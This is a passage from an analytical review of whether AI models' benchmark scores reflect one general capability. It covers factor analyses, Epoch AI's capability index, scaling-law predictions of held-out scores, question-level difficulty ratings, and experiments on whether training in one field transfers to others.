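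The drop in correlation after removing size doesn't count against a general ability. Suppose one ability accounts for 64% of the variance in every subtask, and size explains 47.4% of the variance in that ability, the figure Kearns obtained for his largest factor. Removing size leaves 0.64 × 0.526 = 0.337 of each subtask's variance from the ability and 0.36 specific to the subtask. The remaining correlation should then be 0.337 / (0.337 + 0.36), or about 0.48, as Kearns found. The same numbers would arise if size raised each score directly and something else caused the remaining correlation, so we can't tell from them whether size works through a general ability.

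Kearns then fitted five-factor analyses to either raw or transformed scores, with or without a term for the influence of size on the factors. The table shows the largest factors from three of these analyses. Communal variance is the variance that the factors together account for, so shares of it aren't comparable with the shares of total variance in the earlier studies.

| Scores | Size term | Shares of communal variance | Variance in each factor that size explains |
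|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

Kearns prefers the model with transformed scores and a size term. He compares it with the analysis of raw scores, where one factor explains 72% of the variance, and concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be "illusory". But the two analyses also differ in whether the scores were transformed. When he transformed the scores and left size out, the variance divided in almost exactly the same way as in his preferred model, so the size term can't have broken up the dominant factor. An analysis of raw scores with a size term would have isolated the effect of including size, but Kearns gives only the fit statistics for it.

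The transformation replaces a score s with log((s − c) / (1 − s)), where c is the score that guessing would give. Kearns had good reason to use it, because it follows from the assumption that performance rises along an S-shaped curve, and it improves the fit. But it also weights differences between models unequally. On a two-option task, moving from 55% to 60% counts twice as much as moving from 75% to 80%. With 250 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about three points, so the transformation enlarges the noise in the weakest models' scores.

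Rotation could also account for some of the change. Factor analysis determines how many dimensions the scores need, but the analyst can rotate the axes without changing the correlations that the factors predict. Suppose half of the tests load at 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on a second factor, and the other half load at 0.8 and −0.4. The general factor then accounts for 80% of the common variance. If the analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, half of the tests load at 0.85 and 0.28, the other half load at 0.28 and 0.85, and each factor accounts for 50%. Both versions predict correlations of 0.80 within each half and 0.48 between the halves, so they fit the data equally well.

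Kearns also let his factors correlate, so a general ability can reappear as the correlation between them, and squared loadings no longer divide the shared variance cleanly. His three large factors all rise with model size, so they probably correlate to some degree. To test whether a general factor lies above them, he would have to fit one explicitly, as Hardy and colleagues did with their hierarchical and bifactor structures.

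*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) shows how much the choice of rotation can affect the results. It used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each test towards one large loading and many small ones. Varimax tends to divide a general factor among several narrower ones. The paper kept eight factors and concluded that scores on seven of them depend on specialized training instead of size, because the models with the highest scores have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. That conclusion conflicts with Kearns's, though a few top performers are weaker evidence about the effect of size than a trend across thousands of models.

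The fit statistics don't settle the dispute over the factor either. With transformed scores, adding size slightly worsened the comparative fit index, from 0.984 to 0.978, but improved the Akaike information criterion, which favors statistical models that make the observed scores likely and penalizes extra parameters. This is good evidence that knowing an AI model's size helps predict its scores, but size would help whether it worked through one ability, through three, or on each subtask separately.

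Kearns interprets the three factors as capabilities that appear one after another as models get larger. Simple counting and parsing improve first, then tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and finally tasks that require keeping track of many steps. The factors may instead group tasks by difficulty. Weak models differ from each other mainly on easy tasks and strong models mainly on hard ones, which can make tasks of similar difficulty correlate more closely even if all the tasks depend on a single ability.

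Other estimates suggest that size is an important cause but not the only one. Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size, and in Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count explained about 25% of the variance in the general factor. A benchmark score therefore provides information about performance on other tests that parameter count alone doesn't. The score is often the only evidence available, since Krakauer found parameter counts for just 13 of the 39 models he studied.

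### Release date and the reported fall

Those 39 models range from GPT-2 in February 2019 to systems released in December 2025. Krakauer took their scores on 14 benchmarks from technical reports and similar documents, and found scores for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. For his main analysis he used the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the programming test HumanEval. The first component captured 90% of the variance. With random scores for 19 models on five tests, it would capture more than 41% only about one time in twenty.

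To remove the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. He then analysed how far each model scored above or below these lines. All ten correlations remained positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the variance. A straight line can't account for uneven progress, so some effect of date may remain.

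Models released close together also tend to keep their order across the five benchmarks, which suggests that the general factor reflects more than newer models being better. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Both shares are well above what random scores would normally give. These comparisons don't rule out size, training data or budget as explanations, because all three can differ between models released in the same month.

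Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialized. On four of the five benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models up to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the middle of that year, and 64% among four later models. The later models include reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

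The first component's 64% share of the variance carries almost no information. Four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a first component of roughly 60%, because data from so few models can't contain four independent patterns. Krakauer's second eigenvalue for this group, 1.88, is also too high. Four standardized tests have a total variance of four, so a first component of 64% leaves only 1.44 for all the others. The error seems to come from a scaling that inflates eigenvalues in small samples, and correcting it gives about 1.41. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the second dimension suggestive.

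The earlier drop, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, is based on seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to real divergence between developers' methods. But average scores on these benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, and when scores approach the maximum, strong models have less room to differ, which can by itself lower the correlations. When Krakauer added models one by one in order of release, the first component never explained less than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks, although the early models dominate that calculation.

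He also looked for specialization beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the five benchmark scores and correlating what remained. The ten correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same mean. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that does better than expected on one test must do worse on others. When the leftover scores on k tests sum to zero and have equal variance, their mean correlation is −1 / (k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

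But the arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs stay positive. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. This grouping is better evidence of specialization than the negative mean, though it comes from only 19 models. If it holds up, a writer could predict a model's performance in advanced science somewhat better from a high standing in competition mathematics than from an equally high standing in programming.

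### Developers who train for everything

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same method to a wider range of tests. It uses the 39 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component has positive weights on every benchmark but captures only about half of the variance. Epoch AI's separate study of correlations, which found a median of 0.73, implied about 75% of the variance. The wider collection includes video, computer use and long tasks for software agents, which may explain part of the difference.

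A second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to some tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and connected it with Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

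The component is weak, and Epoch AI's method of filling gaps in the table may have strengthened it. Epoch AI replaced each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, weighted by similarity. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its filled-in scores will resemble theirs. The method can also make the first component look stronger, because it predicts missing scores from patterns in the existing ones.

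Epoch AI uses the result to contrast two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all.

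Past AI systems include examples of each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because an emphasis on agents didn't bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialized training data, but notes that such training might still carry over to other tasks.

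Whether the general factor is deep or contingent, it is reasonable to claim that a model with high scores elsewhere will do well on tasks that many customers pay for, because developers have probably worked on them. If the factor is deep, the model should also do well on tasks that no developer has worked on. If it is contingent, there is little reason to expect this, and the writer should limit the claim to the kinds of work that developers are known to pursue. Outsiders often can't tell which tasks developers have worked on, since developers rarely publish a full account of their training data.

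Epoch AI proposes giving models an unusual test that they can't have seen in training and checking whether the results follow the general component. But it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data are secret. Tests that leading models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, so the published examples may make models look less general than they are.

### A ranking of many systems and the breadth of one

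Even in the deep world, a strong general factor wouldn't show that any model can do most things, because correlations only compare models with one another. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses physical ability as an analogy. People's results on different athletic tests would correlate, and the common factor would correspond to fitness. If someone ranks high on that factor, we have good reason to expect them to sprint fast, but no reason to expect them to fly. A test that everyone fails has no variance, so it can't correlate with anything, and factor analysis won't reveal a weakness that all models share.

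Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose measuring the breadth of a single system instead. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and record the proportion ψ(h) that the system solves at each level. Capability Ψ is the area under the resulting curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

The spread is defined as S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh is larger when more of the successes come at high difficulty. Generality is defined as 1/S. It is infinite for a system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and it falls when a system misses easy tasks while solving hard ones.

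Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so Ψ = 5, M = 12.5 and the spread is zero. Another solves half of the tasks at every level. It also has Ψ = 5, but M = 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality 0.2. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at each level, both would score 50%. On an untested task of difficulty 3, the first system would very likely succeed, while the second would have only even odds.

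In experiments by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, individuals could be general without a strong common factor in the population. The researchers gave 23 mazes to 496 people. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in their answers, yet some individuals were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty. The researchers also compared 48 people with 12 programs on letter series, where the task is to continue or complete a sequence of letters. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but less generality than most of the people. They solved hard sequences of that type and failed simple ones of other types.

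An image-recognition comparison gave a similar result. On the least distorted pictures, the accuracy of people and macaques was always above 60%, but none of the six neural networks achieved this consistently. The networks predate current language models, so the result doesn't measure today's systems, but it illustrates how a system can do well overall and still fail on tasks that look easy.

The measure of generality depends on how the researchers define difficulty. Among classifiers that sort iris flowers into species, a type of decision tree was the most general when difficulty meant having neighbours of another species, but a support vector machine was the most general when difficulty meant needing many steps to classify. A common scale of difficulty would be harder to justify for broad collections of language-model benchmarks, though reports could still give the success rate at each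 level of difficulty within a test.

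## Predicting scores on tests a model has not taken

Claim A is about tests a model hasn't taken, but a correlation only describes tests that many models have taken. Researchers can check the claim more directly by hiding some scores, predicting them from the rest and measuring how far off the predictions are. This check is stricter than a correlation because the predictions have to match the scores themselves, not only how models compare with one another. It also reveals when a statistical structure fits the noise in one sample, as the best-fitting structure for the open leaderboard did.

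A test of these predictions is stricter when researchers hide every score on a benchmark, because they then have to judge its difficulty from the questions. If they hide only one model's score on a benchmark that a hundred other models have taken, they can still tell from the other scores how hard it is.

### How much a correlation helps

When two tests correlate at r, the best straight-line prediction of a model's standardized score on one is r times its standardized score on the other. This leaves 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. The table also gives the chance that whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other, which is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if scores follow a normal distribution.

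| Correlation | Error that remains | Chance of ordering two models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 90% | 64% |
| 0.56 | 83% | 69% |
| 0.73 | 68% | 76% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 86% |

Several studies found that scores on two tests typically have a correlation of about 0.73. If scores on a new test have a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing a model's score on one other test reduces the typical prediction error from 20 points to about 14, and a 95% interval still extends 27 points either way. In the earlier example of models in a narrow band of ability, the correlation was 0.43, so a model's score on one test does little to predict its score on another.

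Using more tests helps, but only up to a limit. If k tests all correlate at r with one another and with the new test, their average accounts for

kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

of the variance in the new scores. With r = 0.73, this is 53% for one test, 68% for five and 70% for ten, and it never exceeds 73%. The other 27% belongs to the new test alone, so the error can't fall below √0.27, or 52%, of its original size. In this simple case, an index built from forty benchmarks would predict a new one only slightly better than an average of five.

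### One capability and a curve for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors. The method gives each AI model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve connects them:

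score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, but it applies to a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its answer to one question.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the method can compare models that have no test in common. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.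 To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an estimated capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 3, GPT-4's predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (1.60 − 2.2))), or 14%, and GPT-5's is 79%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on one test and 65 on the other, so a percentage from one test can't be used directly as the prediction for another.

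Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark, which readers can use to look up the expected score of a model with a given ECI.

### How large the errors are

Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 and an R² (the proportion of variance explained) of 0.86. They list these figures under a heading that covers both the full fit and tenfold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time. The 0.0098 is probably the error on hidden scores, because the Akaike information criterion they report implies a mean squared error of about 0.005 for the full fit. If so, the typical error is about ten percentage points on hidden scores and seven on scores used in the fit.

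The R² of 0.86 overstates how informative the capability estimates are. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so the average score on each benchmark alone explains much of the variance. Within single benchmarks, R² averages 0.71 where there are more than 25 scores and 0.81 where there are more than 40. An R² of 0.71 leaves 54% of the error that would result from always guessing the benchmark's average. These figures appear to come from the full fit, so the error on hidden scores would be larger.

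Predicting METR's time horizons is a better test of claim A, because METR's tasks are not among the 38 benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability (C) to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the models METR had measured. The line predicted the time horizons of the other 40% with an R² of 0.85. The fitted time horizon is exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, which is just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5.

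Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well. Only 18 of the 38 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified involves software, as METR's tasks do, but its R² was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. With so few models, this may be chance, but a test on the same subject isn't always the best predictor.

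The R² of 0.85 still allows large errors, because the prediction is on a logarithmic scale and the models' time horizons differ enormously. If one standard deviation in time horizon were a sixfold difference, the typical error would be a factor of two. The random split put old and new models in both the fitting and test sets, so it didn't test whether the fitted line holds for models more capable than any in the data.

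### Errors that follow a pattern

A single capability does not fully predict scores, because some of the remaining errors depend on the developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images. A prediction for a new test in either area should therefore take the developer into account.

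Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 has the mathematics scores expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether capability estimates are higher on the tests that developers publicize. They compared nine benchmarks created since 2024 on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with ten from the same period on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicized set, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of this size (the average p-value was 0.22).

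The result is some evidence against the idea that benchmark scores rise together only because developers work on every benchmark. If developers improved only the scores they report, the difference should have been much larger. But a developer can train a model on the same kind of work as a benchmark without publishing the model's score on that benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how models do on work that developers have ignored.

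The method is least reliable for new and very hard benchmarks, because very different curves can fit scores near zero. Suppose the best model so far has a capability of 2.5 and scores 2% on a new test. A curve with slope 2 and difficulty 4.45 fits that score, and so does a curve with slope 6 and difficulty 3.15. For a model with a capability of 3.2, the shallow curve predicts 8% and the steep one 57%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A writer who used the curve to predict what the next model can't do could easily understate that model's capability.

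### From weak models to strong ones

The approach goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They described each model by three numbers instead of one. The numbers are the first three principal components of its scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. In 77 base models, which had not yet had instruction tuning, the first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and all three captured about 97%. The expected accuracy on another task is then

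σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a),

where S₁ to S₃ are the model's components and the task determines the other numbers.

The name comes from scaling laws, which relate performance to the computing power used in training. Within a family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, the first component rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Because families differ in how much compute they need for a given level of capability, using the first component let Ruan and colleagues combine models from 21 families in one analysis better than compute alone would have.

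The researchers fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. Four of the tasks were thought to be unpredictable because small models do no better than chance on them and larger ones suddenly succeed. These were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and left GSM8K out of the eight benchmarks, since it might have revealed the models' arithmetic ability. The predictions followed the rise in scores and had a much lower mean squared error than predictions from training compute.

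Ruan and colleagues also predicted how much a model gains on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. Task-bound wording specifies how the model was prompted, but if the gain is predictable, a result under one prompting method is evidence about results under another.

Two further tests used AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of agent tasks that require a model to act over many rounds. For each, the researchers fitted a curve without the top tenth of models and then predicted the scores of those models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. All three predictions were close, although the models used for fitting had scored over ten points lower. HumanEval, a programming test, had a large weight in both curves. These results support extending claims from question-and-answer tests to agent tasks, but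 three predictions are too few to establish an error rate.

Researchers who know the hidden scores can unintentionally choose the method that predicts them best. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the curves remained accurate for the four tasks that had been considered unpredictable.

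### Nineteen hidden subtasks

Kearns compared three ways of predicting scores on 19 subtasks of BBH. He hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, using either his five factors, which take model size into account, or five principal components. He then fitted the relationship between these estimates and the hidden subtask's scores on the bottom 80% of those scores, and predicted the top 20%. The third method used only parameter count. Errors are on his transformed scale, not in percentage points.

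| Method | Mean squared error, average | Mean squared error, median subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 1.156 | 0.528 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.680 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 | 1.764 |

The factors had lower error than the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, which involves working out when something could have happened, accounts for about 70% of that difference. Kearns seems to have treated the two sets of errors as independent samples. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant, so the comparison doesn't show that his factors predict better than the components.

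Both methods predicted scores better than parameter count did on all 19 subtasks. This is clearer evidence than the correlations that a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others, beyond what its size predicts. But all the subtasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. The fitting also used about 3,500 models' scores on each "hidden" subtask, so only the best results on that subtask were new.

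### Predicting success on a single question

All these methods learn a test's difficulty from scores, so they can't predict results on a test that no model has taken. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty from the questions themselves. Its system, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

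In one story, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look may rate 4 on the scale for understanding other minds and 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written criteria for each scale. They then gave the questions to 15 models, from early GPT-3-era systems to OpenAI's o1. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions rated no higher than that level on every other scale.

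For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from the 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when they left whole tasks out of training, and 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the question text did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new tasks (0.79), and its performance fell sharply on new benchmarks.

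A benchmark average alone can't show which questions a model will get right. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, the best guess without more information is an 80% chance on each of them, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Predicting whether the model will complete a particular task therefore requires information about the task as well as the model.

The ratings also gave fairly accurate probabilities. On hidden benchmarks, the predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about four percentage points on average. Overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another in this figure, so the error in predicting a single benchmark's average may be larger.

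Part of the success may come from recognizing questions that are hard for every model, which alone could let a classifier do better than chance. Recognizing such questions would help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but it isn't evidence that one model's scores carry over to new tests. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted almost as well as all 19, so success on these questions may depend on fewer dimensions than their scheme contains.

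### One dimension or several

The ADeLe Team, which includes the developers of these scales, criticizes the ECI for reducing each model to one number that depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's ECI can shift when new results arrive, even if the model's own scores stay the same. An ADeLe ability score depends only on the model's answers and the ratings of the questions.

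The ADeLe Team also argues that a model with just one to three capabilities couldn't perform as unevenly as people observe. But uneven performance is compatible with so few dimensions, since they describe differences between models and leave out any weakness that all models share.

Researchers outside Epoch AI have extended the ECI to four dimensions, partly so that people and AI models can share a scale. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can represent both. In the four-axis version, the expected score is

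c + (1 − c) σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d),

where c is the score from guessing, θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, λ₁ to λ₄ are the weights the benchmark gives them, and d is its difficulty. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-and-answer tests.

This version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional fit to the same data. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of four axes. The axes became consistent only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Several dimensions probably predict better than one, but the available scores don't determine which ones.

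### How new the hidden tests were

The studies differ most in what they knew about the hidden results.

| Study | What it hid | What it knew about the hidden test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A tenth of all scores at a time | Other models' scores on it | Typical error of about 10 points |
| Ruan and colleagues | Stronger models' scores | Weaker models' scores on it | Lower error than from training compute |
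| Kearns | The top fifth of scores on one subtask | The lower four-fifths | Lower error than from parameter count on all 19 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole benchmarks | Only the questions | AUC of 0.75 |

These results support a fairly specific claim about a model's general capability. For an established benchmark the model hasn't taken, a writer can give an expected score with a margin of about twenty points either way, which is twice the typical error. For a benchmark no model has taken, a model's rank is easier to predict than its score, because the benchmark's difficulty is unknown. Even the rank is uncertain when models are close. At a correlation of 0.73, the model that leads on one test will trail on another about one time in four.

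Hidden benchmarks may also be too similar to the ones used for fitting to count as untested tasks. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. The ADeLe ratings show similar gaps in the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues used. Few questions require much skill in expressing oneself, only about 300 test the understanding of other minds, and few involve acting over many steps. Predicting scores on one such benchmark from scores on the others can't show how well the predictions work for tasks that all of them leave out.

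ADeLe's results suggest that predictions get worse as tasks become less familiar. Its advantage over guessing was about a quarter smaller on entirely new benchmarks than on new questions from familiar tasks. The AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for OpenAI's o1 and the other reasoning models, but much less for the largest non-reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data, such as a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. They expect broader training data to reverse most of the decline, but they haven't yet tested this.

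## Training experiments: whether a gain on one task carries over to others

A training experiment can show whether training a model in mathematics also makes it better at coding. Correlations and held-out predictions can't, because the developer may have trained the model for both. In the experiment, researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then give the original and the copy the same coding test. The two have the same size, release date and earlier training data, so the mathematics training must have caused any difference beyond chance.

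Transfer is improvement on tasks that a model was not trained on. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one ability determines performance on every task, transfer should be large between almost all tasks. In its "contingent" world, transfer should be small unless two tasks share something specific.

### A ratio of gains

The transfer ratio compares the two kinds of gain:

T = (gain on untrained tasks) / (gain on trained tasks).

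A ratio of 1 means the other tasks improved as much as the trained one. Zero means no transfer, and a negative ratio means the training made performance on the other tasks worse.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields, and tested every copy on all four. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

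| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The copy trained on mathematics gained 25.7 points in mathematics and an average of 7.3 points in the other three fields, so its transfer ratio is 7.3 / 25.7, or 0.28. The copy trained on logic gained almost twice as much in the other fields (13.7 points), but its ratio is lower, 0.18, because its score on logic rose so much. Both gains are therefore worth reporting along with the ratio.

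Training on problems about which islanders are lying raised the MATH-500 score nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because all four kinds of training may have fixed the same simple fault. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%. It must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below guessing, so the nine-point gain in science may come entirely from giving readable answers more often.

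In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model scored 13% on MATH-500 before training, 55% after a stage of imitating examples and 65% after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes part of the jump to the answer template, which the model learned in the imitation stage. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. Such examples are unlikely to teach much reasoning, but they can teach a model how to lay out an answer. Transfer ratios are therefore more convincing when the original model already scores well above guessing.

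### Mathematics training and other subjects

The best-known comparison of training methods is Huan, Li and colleagues' *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy was trained to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

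| Tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The RL copy's transfer ratio is 0.80 for other reasoning tasks and 0.29 for tasks that need little reasoning. The SFT copy's ratios are 0.69 and −1.11, so it lost more on tasks that need little reasoning than it gained in mathematics. (The paper gives the RL copy's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 public reasoning models, though those models also differed in other ways.

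ACPBench, a test of planning, has a large influence on these ratios. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and the trained copies scored between 65% and 69%, including one trained on short solutions without long reasoning that improved by less than five points in mathematics. The most likely explanation is that the original model wasn't answering in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the ratio for other reasoning falls to 0.36 for RL and 0.04 for SFT, which strengthens the case for RL over this kind of SFT but weakens the case for broad transfer.

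The paper's measure, the Transferability Index, averages each test's gain relative to its starting score, which gives even more weight to tests with low starting scores. The SFT copy scores slightly higher than the RL copy on other reasoning under the stated formula, at 86% against 84%. The published values, 69% for SFT and 80% for RL, instead match the ratio of average gains in points.

SFT's losses may also come partly from changes in how the model writes its answers. HaluEval asks whether a text contains invented facts, and the SFT copy's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far worse than answering yes or no at random. Huan and colleagues found that habits this copy had learned from the mathematics solutions appeared in all kinds of answers. When asked for a resignation email, it departed from the original model's most likely wording 158 times, often with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", compared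 with 14 times for the RL copy.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments like this one stop too early. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions that all reached the correct answer. After one pass through the data, they too found little transfer. They then continued for eight passes. Scores on several tests outside mathematics dipped at first, then recovered and ended above the original model's.

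| Test | Before training | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, final summary only | Number game, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 82.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
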